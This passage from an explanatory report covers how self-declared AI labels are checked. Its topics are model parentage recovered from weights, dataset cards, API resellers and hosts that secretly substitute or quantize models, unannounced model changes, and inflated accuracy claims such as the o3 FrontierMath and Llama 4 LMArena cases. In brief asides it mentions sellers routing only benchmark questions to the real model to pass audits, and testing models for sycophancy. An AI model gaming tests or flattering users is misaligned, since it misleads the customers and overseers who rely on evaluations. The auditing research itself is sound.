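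These shares come from one sample in 2023. Five collections supplied 1,711 of its 1,858 datasets, so a mistake repeated within one collection could have changed the results considerably. The researchers also counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial license. Those terms forbid using the outputs to build competing models, but they may not bind people who did not generate the data.

### Recovering a model's parent from its weights

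Some AI licenses require anyone who modifies a model to keep its restrictions, so a missing or false parent tag can hide restrictions that still apply. It can also hide copying. Bin Adil and Aamir describe a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group published evidence that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. On one measure, the two models had a correlation of 0.927, whereas unrelated models usually score between about 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the claim, and no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis.

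Researchers can investigate such cases by comparing models' weights, the numbers that determine their output. Further training usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derived model's weights remain similar to its parent's. Models that started separately lack this similarity, even if they have the same design. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, samples a model's weights and compares them with those at the same positions in 37 well-known base models. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 for similarity to its parent and 0.003 for similarity to an unrelated model of the same shape.

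In the main test, modelDNA picked the right parent from eight candidates for all 13 models and produced no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs. The test used parentage that organizations had documented outside the tags, so it does not measure how many tags on Hugging Face are false. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had added layers to its parent. It also cannot detect distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's outputs without copying its weights. Deliberately rearranging a model's weights can defeat some of the tool's measures.

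*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents another method that needs only the weights. It correctly identified three of ten public models as relatives of LLaMA-2 and the other seven as unrelated. Hugging Face could use such checks to test a parent tag when someone uploads a model, much as traffic tests check a privacy label.

Some ways of filling in a blank tag take less work, but they rely on what uploaders wrote. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) found the recorded parent among the model names in the card's text in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) used models' configuration files and other tags to predict missing licenses and methods of derivation. Their predictions more than doubled the number of license chains they could trace, from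 60,965 to 131,356, while the share with incompatible licenses rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%. If the predictions are right, blank tags hide many license conflicts, but the newly traced chains are not much more likely to contain one than the chains that could already be traced.

### Dataset cards and what the datasets contain

A dataset card, which is the dataset's README file, is the nearest thing to a datasheet on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards* recommends including information about potential biases. In the February audit, Jewitt and colleagues found no README for 34.7% of the 3,338 datasets in their chains. So at most 65.3% could have had a full datasheet there, and the real share is probably much lower because a README can be very short.

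Checking a dataset's description means looking at the data or tracing where they came from. Mahari and colleagues had volunteers search about 500 papers for the original sources of the text in their collections, because repackaging often obscures them. Descriptions can be very wrong. According to Jewitt and colleagues, Books3 circulated under an MIT tag but contained 196,640 books taken from a pirate library without the copyright owners' permission. The owners objected, and a Danish rights group forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023. In a later case against Anthropic over pirated books, a US court held that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

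### Bills of materials and linked documents

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components, such as its parent model, datasets and licenses. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100. The basic structural fields were always filled in, but only 73% of the lists named a license and 39% named any datasets. A generated list makes the uploader's declarations easier to search, but it repeats any errors in them.

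An empty field can also wrongly suggest that a developer has disclosed nothing. Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) give the example of OLMo 2 in *ES-Trace*. A generator reported the model's energy use as missing, although a paper linked from the model's page gives a figure of 131 megawatt-hours. The researchers examined 26 code-writing models on 20 subjects, including consent, licensing, pay and emissions. A language model answered five questions about each subject in each document, from whether the document mentioned the subject to whether it gave something a reader could verify. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 for model cards alone and 2.82 once the researchers followed links to papers, dataset cards and other documents. They kept the highest score among a model's documents, so adding documents could not lower it, but the size of the increase shows that audits limited to cards miss a lot. The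 scores measure disclosure, not whether the developers' statements are true.

Some links led to information about the wrong model. StarCoder2-15B got full marks for emissions because of a paper that gives figures only for the two smaller StarCoder2 models. Two Qwen cards linked to code repositories that had since changed to describe a newer generation of models, so the labels drifted without anyone editing the cards.

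Training-data tags can also be accurate but incomplete. Of the six instruction-tuned models that declared datasets, five listed only data from later stages of training and left out the much larger body of text used at the start. Xu and colleagues found where the earlier data was declared for four of the five by following the parent tags back one to three steps. They couldn't do so for the fifth, one of IBM's Granite models, because its parent tag names the model itself.

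## The model name on an API, checked against the model that answers

The tools that recover a model's parent compare weights, so they work only on models that people can download. Many customers never receive the weights and instead use a model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. They send a request that names a model, such as "gpt-5", and get text back. Nothing in the text proves which model wrote it, so the name is also a self-declared label.

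The model name can be inaccurate in different ways, depending on who runs the service. A reseller that passes requests on to other companies' models can send some requests to a cheaper model than the one named. A company that hosts a downloadable model on its own computers can compress it or change its settings to save money. The developer can replace the model and keep the name. In each case, the model card and system card a customer has read may describe a different model from the one that answers.

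### The audit as a statistical test

A model's answer about its own identity can be wrong. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three models from other developers a hidden instruction that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models then identified themselves correctly much less often. A single answer is also weak evidence because a model's word choice is partly random, so an auditor has to collect many answers and work out whether they could plausibly have come from the named model.

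Cai and colleagues set this up as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the API gives each possible answer with the same probability as the named model would. The auditor measures how far the API's answers depart from those probabilities and rejects the null hypothesis if the departure is larger than chance would usually produce. A false alarm is a rejection when the seller is honest, and auditors usually set its rate in advance, often at 5%. Power is the chance of a rejection when the seller has substituted another model. A reader needs both figures, because a test that never rejects the null hypothesis has no false alarms but also no power.

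A seller can lower the power by substituting only some of the time. If a share *s* of requests goes to the substitute, the answers come from a mixture:

*P*(actual) = (1 − *s*) × *P*(named) + *s* × *P*(substitute).

Suppose the named model gets 90% of test questions right, a cheaper one gets 60%, and the seller sends 10% of requests to the cheaper one. The seller's expected score is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%. With 200 questions, an honest seller's score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. The 3-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors, too small to detect reliably. An auditor who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate would catch this seller about 40% of the time, and would need roughly 670 questions to raise that to 80%. If every request went to the cheaper model, 20 questions would usually be enough to detect the substitution.

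The calculation also assumes that the seller treats test questions like any others. Cai and colleagues point out that a seller could recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

Comparing whole answers uses more information than marking them right or wrong. In the method of Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, the auditor collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the API, and as many from a trusted copy of the model. The auditor then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they match. If both sets come from the same model, an API answer should resemble a reference answer as closely as it resembles another API answer. The test statistic is

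(average similarity among API answers) + (average similarity among reference answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

The test statistic has an expected value of zero if the two models are the same. To see how large it gets by chance, the auditor computes it many times on pairs of samples that both came from the reference model. In trials with 250 answers from each side and a false alarm rate of 5%, the test's median power against compressed and watermarked models was 77.4%.

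A rejection still doesn't prove that the seller substituted another model, because false alarms make up a larger share of rejections when substitution is rare. Labels for rare properties can mislead for the same reason. If one seller in ten substitutes, and a test has 70% power and a 5% false alarm rate, only 61% of the sellers it flags have substituted a model.

### Resellers

Some developers do not sell API access in certain countries, including China and Russia, and many researchers find the official prices high, so some use unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences and found 92 projects that used language model APIs, 21 of them through an unofficial reseller. They then searched GitHub for the resellers' addresses, which led them to 17 resellers and 187 papers. Individuals who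 gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 resellers.

Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, for a total of 24 endpoints (one model at one seller). They used a fingerprinting program called LLMmap, which sends chosen questions and finds which of 60 known models gives the most similar answers. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. Three more endpoints matched the advertised model, but their answers differed unusually much from its known answers.

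| Nearest match at the 11 failing endpoints | Endpoints | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A small open model from another developer | 4 | GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B |
| A more expensive model from the same developer | 4 | GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5 |
| Another version of the same developer's model | 3 | DeepSeek-Reasoner matched DeepSeek-Chat |

Only the four endpoints in the first row clearly fit the pattern of a seller saving money by substituting a much cheaper model. A reseller has little reason to supply GPT-5 to someone who paid for GPT-5-mini, so some of these mismatches may be routing mistakes or fingerprinting errors.

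The evidence in the most striking case is weaker than it looks. All three resellers sold GPT-5. The fingerprint matched GPT-5 at one, but at the other two the nearest match was GLM-4-9B, a free model small enough to run on one graphics card. Yet on competition mathematics problems, these two endpoints were only about 2 to 8 percentage points less accurate than OpenAI's own API. Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, solved 3.3% of these problems when Zhang and colleagues tested it, so it is hard to believe that GLM-4-9B wrote all the answers. The fingerprints were not close matches either. Their distances from GLM-4-9B were 20.9 and 23.5, while every official model was within about 20 of its own reference. The two resellers may have mixed two models, or changed GPT-5's settings so much that the program picked the wrong match. Gao and colleagues' test also found that the answers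 from both differed from OpenAI's, so something had changed, but Zhang and colleagues accept that a fingerprint does not prove which model is answering.

LLMmap's measured false-alarm rate is too low to explain all 11 failures. The researchers tested the tool on six of their own endpoints, where they knew the model. It wrongly flagged endpoints serving the named model 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. With a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 endpoints serving the named model would produce fewer than one failure on average. A reseller's undisclosed settings could raise that rate, though probably not to nearly half.

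Checking only a model's identity can miss a large drop in accuracy. Gemini-2.5-flash matched its name at all three resellers, but it answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% on Google's API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced the amount of reasoning the model does before answering. Because the drop was almost the same at all three, the cause may be a shared supplier or the way the resellers' software handled requests.

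Other signals buyers might use did little better. One reseller marks some of its offers as distilled, degraded or of unknown origin, and the researchers chose only those it marked as official. Six of its eight endpoints matched the advertised model, compared with seven of 16 at the other two resellers, so the mark may have helped, but two endpoints still did not match. Price did not predict how much accuracy fell, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest effect. Elsewhere in this market, sellers have started to post "model verification passed" badges, which are also self-declared labels.

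*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of answers seemed to come from the named model at ten commercial gateways, services that offer many developers' models through one account. The researchers trained a classifier on answers from the official APIs, using features such as the number of reasoning steps and whether the final answer was right. They then sent each gateway 55 questions five times. On OpenAI's own API, the classifier recognized 97% of GPT-5's answers. Of the nine gateways that sold GPT-5, five scored between 89% and 97%, and the other four scored 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%. The 48% score is consistent with a gateway sending about half the requests to another model, but altered settings could also produce it.

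Gateways that did well on identity were not always accurate in their other declarations, such as price. Lin and colleagues compared bills for GPT-4o with published prices and found that eight of ten gateways charged the right amount. One of the other two charged 63% too much, although the classifier recognized about 90% of its GPT-4o answers.

### Hosts that compress or reconfigure a model

Hosts of open models can save money more subtly by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits so that it needs less memory and usually runs faster. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine hosts, each selling one of four Llama models, against the weights that Meta had published. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they flagged 11 endpoints, including all four of Perplexity's. One of those four was about as far from the real Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.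 Only two of the nine hosts had disclosed changes that could affect the answers.

One of those two, Together AI, disclosed that it quantized models, yet all its endpoints passed. The paper declares that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that the researchers shared nothing with the hosts before publication. Their code is public, so others can rerun the test.

The results are more than two years old and are weak evidence of how these companies behave today, but the method's limits still apply. Cai and colleagues found that when a host sent 20% of requests to a quantized copy of a large Llama model, the test's power fell to about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. They also found that trained classifiers, which can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, did no better than chance at telling a model from its quantized copy. On a standard knowledge test, Llama-3-70B scored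 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% when quantized.

If the scores are that close, many customers would not mind the change. Whether the label is false depends on which versions the name covers, and auditors have to decide that when they write the null hypothesis, because names rarely include the precision. Gao and colleagues accepted 32-bit and 16-bit versions as the named model, while a newer audit also accepts 8-bit versions. The same 8-bit deployment could therefore pass the newer test and fail the older one.

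Honest hosts also differ for reasons unrelated to saving money. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts and to their own copies of two models, with randomness turned off. No host's output exactly matched the output of their copies. Differences in hardware and software were probably enough to cause this. A test that compares every host with one reference copy may therefore flag honest hosts as dishonest.

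### Detecting a substitute that answers one request in ten

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) addresses both honest hosts that differ from each other and dishonest ones that substitute another model only occasionally. Its premise is that an honest host's settings shift all its answers a little, whereas a substitute model produces a few answers that are very unusual for the named model.

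The auditor needs the named model's weights and sends 200 different prompts, collecting one answer to each. For every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer, the auditor computes its surprisal, which is higher the less likely the named model was to choose it. The answer's score is

*z* = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation.

The auditor then adjusts for the host's settings by finding the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at which the 200 scores average about zero, and counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the limit on such answers, the researchers ran the named model themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, hidden instructions, repetition penalties and levels of precision. They chose a limit high enough that each configuration would pass at least 95% of the time, which came to between five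 and eight answers out of 200.

This is why the method can work when the average score in the worked example fails. If 20 of the 200 answers come from another model, they barely change the average, but the method needs only six to nine of them to stand out.

The researchers tested 26 endpoints serving one of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. They had classified all 26 as honest from the hosts' documentation and a short check, and the false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 at each. To measure power, they mixed real answers from substitute models into answers from the named model. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, which covered different substitutes and both short and long answers. Gao and colleagues' test, adapted to the same number of requests and the same range of honest settings, had no power in the settings where the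 researchers compared the two tests.

All three misses involved the previous release of the named model, Qwen3.6-27B. Power was 0.33 and 0.42 for short answers from two hosts, and zero for long answers from one of them. Doubling the requests to 400 raised power to 0.62 and 0.71 for the short answers but left it at zero for the long ones. A seller who wanted to avoid detection could therefore substitute the previous release, which may also be the change customers are least likely to notice.

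Mei and colleagues made the substitutions themselves, so their results show which substitutions the test can detect, not how often sellers make them. An audit takes less than 16 cents in API charges and a few minutes on a graphics processor, so regular checks are practical. But customers cannot use the method on the closed models that unofficial resellers mostly sell, such as GPT-5 and Gemini, because only the developers have the weights.

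Sellers could make this checking unnecessary by using processors that run a model in a protected area and issue a signed statement of which software and weights they loaded. In a trial by Cai and colleagues with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced text output per second by less than 3%. The customer then has to trust the chip's maker instead of the seller. The seller also has to agree to use the method, and sellers who secretly substitute another model are the least likely to agree.

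### Changes under an unchanged name

Even a customer who buys directly from the developer may find that the model behind a name has changed. The best-known evidence, now dated, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 while OpenAI still offered both.

| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
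| Correctly judged whether a number was prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Wrote code that ran exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
| Wrote code that ran once extra formatting was removed | 52% | 70% |
| Gave an opinion when asked a survey question | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answered a US medical exam question correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The first version of the study tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Business Insider reported. This encouraged many readers to conclude that GPT-4 had become less capable. In AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that the study confused capability, what a model can do, with behavior, what it does in response to a particular prompt. They wrote that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so testing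 only primes made a change in guessing habits look like a collapse in mathematical ability.

The revised study, whose figures appear in the table, added 500 composite numbers. Its results support the objection for the June version, which answered "composite" about 99% of the time. The March version's 84% accuracy is too high for guessing, but it fell to 59.6% without an instruction to think step by step. The June version no longer followed that instruction and usually gave a one-word answer, though another prompt might have restored the reasoning.

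The coding result shows that a model name can stop predicting the behavior users depend on even when the model has not become less capable. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which looked better in a chat window but kept the code from running when a program used it directly. Without the marks, the June code was better than the March code. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that this is no loss of capability, but a company whose software expected plain code would still have seen it fail. Misra, a GPT user interviewed for Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, described how people come to trust a certain behavior and then find their whole application misbehaving.

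### Dated versions and change notices

In July, Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse but complained about the lack of release notes, asking how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed in undocumented ways. Dated model names partly address this problem. With an undated name, the developer decides when the customer switches to a new model. A customer who requests "gpt-5-2025-08-07" should keep getting the same model until they choose another or the developer retires it, and they can test the replacement before they switch.

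Developers differ in how specific their API model names are. When Zhang and colleagues ran their audit in late 2025, they could request OpenAI's models by date. The names they used for Google's models, such as "gemini-2.5-flash", had a version number but no date, and "deepseek-chat" had neither.

A dated model name helps only if the seller serves that version. Four of the reseller endpoints in that audit had a dated OpenAI name, and two of them failed the fingerprint test, about the same rate as the other endpoints. Even with a dated name, hidden instructions and limits on reasoning can change while the weights stay the same.

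Some APIs return a code called a system fingerprint with each answer, and the code usually changes when the developer replaces the underlying model. In Lin and colleagues' test conversations, OpenAI's API returned one code for GPT-4o, while one gateway returned four. A mismatch like this is a useful warning sign, but the seller reports the code, and a gateway could alter it.

Customers can use change notices to decide when to test again, but not to predict reliably what will break. A notice that GPT-4 had become better at coding in June 2023 would have been accurate, but it would not have warned customers whose programs could not handle the new formatting.

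Customers can also look for unannounced changes. Gao and colleagues point out that their test can use the same API's earlier answers as its reference sample. This doesn't require the model's weights, so it works on closed models too. The customer first needs to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Chen and colleagues ran the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 twice each on the same opinion survey. Between repeat runs, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed, while 27% of answers changed between March and June.

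## Accuracy figures in model cards and product claims, checked by independent tests

Even a customer who gets exactly the model a seller names may not get the accuracy its developer published. Accuracy figures appear in model cards, launch announcements and advertisements, and anyone with access to the model and suitable test questions can check them. Surveys of model cards rarely check these figures, because most measure only whether the cards are complete.

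### What surveys of model cards measure

*What's documented in AI* (Liang et al., 2024), the largest early survey, covered the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (42.8%) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Developers had left many sections of the cards empty. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* reports that by January 2026, 498 of the 500 most-downloaded open models had a card and 376 had fields about safety.

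A model card's safety field may contain claims that no one can test. According to the same paper, safety sections often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test, any failure the developer saw or the conditions that make failures more likely. Puhlfürß and colleagues found that cards rarely explain what affects a model's accuracy, although the original model card format has a section for this. A reader may therefore learn that a model scored 90% without learning when to expect lower accuracy.

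*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers replaced many of the indicators and added companies, but some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

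Like other completeness scores, the index does not test whether published results are true, but a few of its indicators help readers judge whether the results are believable. One is whether the company has released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat its tests. Another is whether it has measured how much its training data overlap with the test questions, and no company disclosed this adequately. A model that has seen the questions in training may have memorized the answers, a problem called contamination. Rerunning the same test would give the same inflated score, so a successful rerun doesn't rule out contamination.

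Some developers who use these models seem to know that published scores have limits. For *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed 95 developers who build on Hugging Face models. About 26% rated benchmark results as critical when choosing a model, compared with 38% for documentation and 40% for model size. When documentation was missing, developers compared several sites or tested the model themselves. Only about 5% of invited developers took part, so the percentages are rough.

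### Epic's sepsis score at another hospital

The best-known declared accuracy figure to fall in an outside test is for a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program is sold by Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, whose documents report an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC, the usual measure of the program's accuracy, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

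*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's program on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the program missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the program before using it and that the researchers had not done so. A different threshold would have changed the number of missed cases but not the AUC, which takes every threshold into account.

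Part of the gap probably came from different patients and a different definition of sepsis. The timing of the predictions also matters. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found an AUC of 0.87 for the same program when predictions from the whole hospital stay were counted. The AUC fell to 0.62 when only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted, and to 0.53 when only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture were counted. The program was partly picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. All three figures are correct, but only the last two are much use for judging the program as an early warning. Epic released a new version in 2022 and recommended that each hospital first train it on its own records, which addresses the difference in patients but not necessarily the timing.

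### A detector tested on academic text and sold for marketing text

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for judging whether a person or an AI had written a text, and until June 2024 advertised it as 98.3% accurate. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US law on deceptive advertising, explained where this figure came from in its *Complaint*. Students in Norway, not Workado, had built the tool's underlying model for an undergraduate thesis on spotting machine-written academic text, and had put it on Hugging Face for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

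The students tested their model on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two, and published all the results. Their best accuracy on non-academic text was 74.5%. Workado advertised the academic result of 98.3%, which was presumably true of academic text, but its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. Workado never ran its own test on such text.

The FTC's summary of the case is also slightly inaccurate. In its April 2025 announcement, the agency gave the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content as 53% and compared it to a coin toss. According to the complaint, the model caught 53.2% of AI-written text, and its overall accuracy was as high as 74.5%. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly recognized about 96% of the human texts. It would then seldom mistake human writing for AI, but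 it would miss nearly half of all AI text. Teachers and editors need to know which kind of mistake to expect, and they can't learn that from a single accuracy figure, whether 98% or 53%.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), which the FTC made final later that year. Workado may not advertise how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence, which it must keep. It also had to notify customers by email. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), it must also post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim, so a customer could see what kind of text an accuracy figure came from.

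### OpenAI's o3 and the extra computation behind its score

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 could solve 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems created by the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and it scored about 10% on Epoch's own test (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*). Newer OpenAI models had passed o3 on the benchmark by then (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*), but the dispute is still useful because much is known about the possible reasons for the gap.

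Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons why OpenAI's result differed from Epoch's. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its attempts. It may have used more test-time compute, which lets a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. Or the two tests may have used different problems, since OpenAI's set had 180 and Epoch's had 290.

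The change in problems cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all 180, o3 would have scored 15.5% (45 out of 290) even if it failed every new problem. Chance is unlikely to explain the rest, because the standard error of a 10% score on 290 problems is less than two points. The model or the way it was run must have differed too.

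When OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, presented the 25% figure, he attributed it to "aggressive test-time compute settings". The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another benchmark and had tested o3 before its release, wrote that the public o3 was "a different model" and that every released compute tier was smaller than the version it had tested. BusinessGhana quotes this statement and the reply from OpenAI's Wenda Zhou, who said the company had optimized the released version for speed and real-world use, so its benchmark results might differ.

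Elliot Glazer, who worked on FrontierMath at Epoch, noted that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each gave two scores, one of about 10% or less and one of 25% or more. The lower score for o3 was close to what Epoch later found, and Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get the higher level of performance. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes the same thing happening earlier with o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32% with a programming tool and Epoch measured 11%. The 25% for o3 was therefore not simply false, but it was a headline figure that did not apply to the product customers could buy.

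Some critics also suspected contamination, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and can see all the statements and solutions except those of a 50-problem holdout set. According to The Decoder, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open about the arrangement, and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement, and extra computation is enough to explain the gap. But Epoch's lower score doesn't rule out contamination, because it came mostly from problems OpenAI could see. Comparing scores on the 50 hidden problems with those on the rest would be a much better check.

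### The Llama 4 version that people could not download

LMArena is a public leaderboard that scores models by votes from visitors, who compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said in its launch text, which Willison reproduces, that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it near the top of the leaderboard. In the same sentence, Meta said the score belonged to "an experimental chat version".

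Meta had not released the experimental version of Maverick. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the version people could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it, below several rival models that had been out for months. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, and The Decoder noted that this version's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Voters apparently like this style, but it is not much help to a company that wants Maverick to write code or summarize contracts.

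In a statement quoted by AI News, Meta answered that it experiments with many variants and that this one was a "chat optimized version" that also did well on LMArena. It separately denied a rumor that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes that LMArena did not expressly forbid customized models and that Meta had labeled its entry "Experimental". LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to please voters (quoted in Willison, 2025), and later changed its rules.

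As with o3, the declared figure was true of some model, and the announcement contained a hint about which one, so both companies could point to their wording when challenged. A rule requiring published scores to come from the released version, at settings customers can buy, would have excluded both headline figures. A rule forbidding only false statements would have done little in either case.

### What happens when someone checks many scores

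Disputes attract attention because something went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often developers' figures are inflated. Epoch AI has compared many developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, with its own runs under a standard procedure, and reports that they match. To see how much the details of a test matter, it also ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but this spread could easily be chance, since one run through 198 questions has a standard error of about three points at a true score of 77%.

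GPQA Diamond scores are easy to check because the questions are available to everyone, each has one right answer among four, and the model needs no tools. Outsiders would soon catch a developer who inflated a score. FrontierMath scores are harder to check because few people can see the problems and the results depend heavily on tools and computing time. This difference fits Meyer and Rowan's expectation that organizations behave better where outsiders can judge the output.

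Developers' claims were also informative in a broader comparison by the score-tracking site LLM Stats. *Coding claims vs hard evidence* compared what developers reported about coding ability with verified tests, community results and votes. Across 49 models the correlation was 0.79, so models with better declared scores usually did better on the other measures too. The correlation could still be this high if every developer exaggerated by a similar amount, because that would raise every score without changing the ranking. The site had claims for 193 models, so it could check only about a quarter of them.

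Figures in a recent launch announcement changed for reasons that outsiders can't see. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) compared versions of OpenAI's announcement of its model Astra. A draft sent to reporters gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the published page gave 99.99%. OpenAI replied that it always verifies results before publication and that such changes are normal. The ARC Prize Foundation's own assessment, with an especially powerful setup, was 99.9%, which supports the published figure for that setup. OpenAI's published scores for other models were less stable. On one test, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and had risen to 83% by the next day.

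Scores for rival models deserve particular caution because the developer often hasn't measured them. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined technical reports on 40 open models and found that 22 had copied some or all of their comparison scores. Only eight had rerun the rival models under the same conditions, and only eight included any third-party test. If a copied score comes from a stricter procedure, the new model will look better than it is.

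The effect of test procedure on a model's score varies widely. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one Qwen model's score on a multiple-choice test changed by 56 points depending on the prompt template and how the tester extracted the answer. Most of that difference came from pairing a template with an unsuitable scoring method, and scores from the three compatible setups were only two points apart. A similar change in scoring method moved Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by 1.6. Even two points can reverse the ranking of closely matched models, so a score reported without its procedure is a poor basis for choosing between them.

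*Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 5,079 results on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and found that 98% lacked at least one detail needed to repeat them. The results covered 401 models, but only 12 had scores from both the developer and someone else, so the collection can't be used to compare declared and observed scores for the other 389.

Outside testers make mistakes too, and a failed rerun does not by itself prove that the original figure was wrong. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the official results of HELM, a large public collection of tests, for three models. On one test, the official records contained blank answers from a model called Pythia, all scored as zero, while the rerun produced real answers and slightly higher scores. On another, the same instructions had selected different questions. A rerun can also fail because the models have changed. *CARE-MH*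 (2026), which repeated earlier tests of mental health chatbots, got almost identical results when every model in the test was the same as before, but some average ratings moved by more than a full point when the researchers had to use newer or substitute models.

### How scaffolds and answer formats change safety scores

Developers test most models directly, by sending a question and scoring the answer, but customers often use them inside a scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether safety scores stay the same when models are used this way. Gringras preregistered the main study, publicly filing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, so that nobody could choose the analysis that gave the most striking result.

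The study tested six leading models from February 2026 and four ways of running them. The first was a direct request. In the second, ReAct, the model could reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. In the third, a second copy of the model criticized the answer, and the first copy could revise it. The fourth, map-reduce, split each question into smaller tasks, had the model answer them separately and combined the results. The tests covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether models refuse the right requests.

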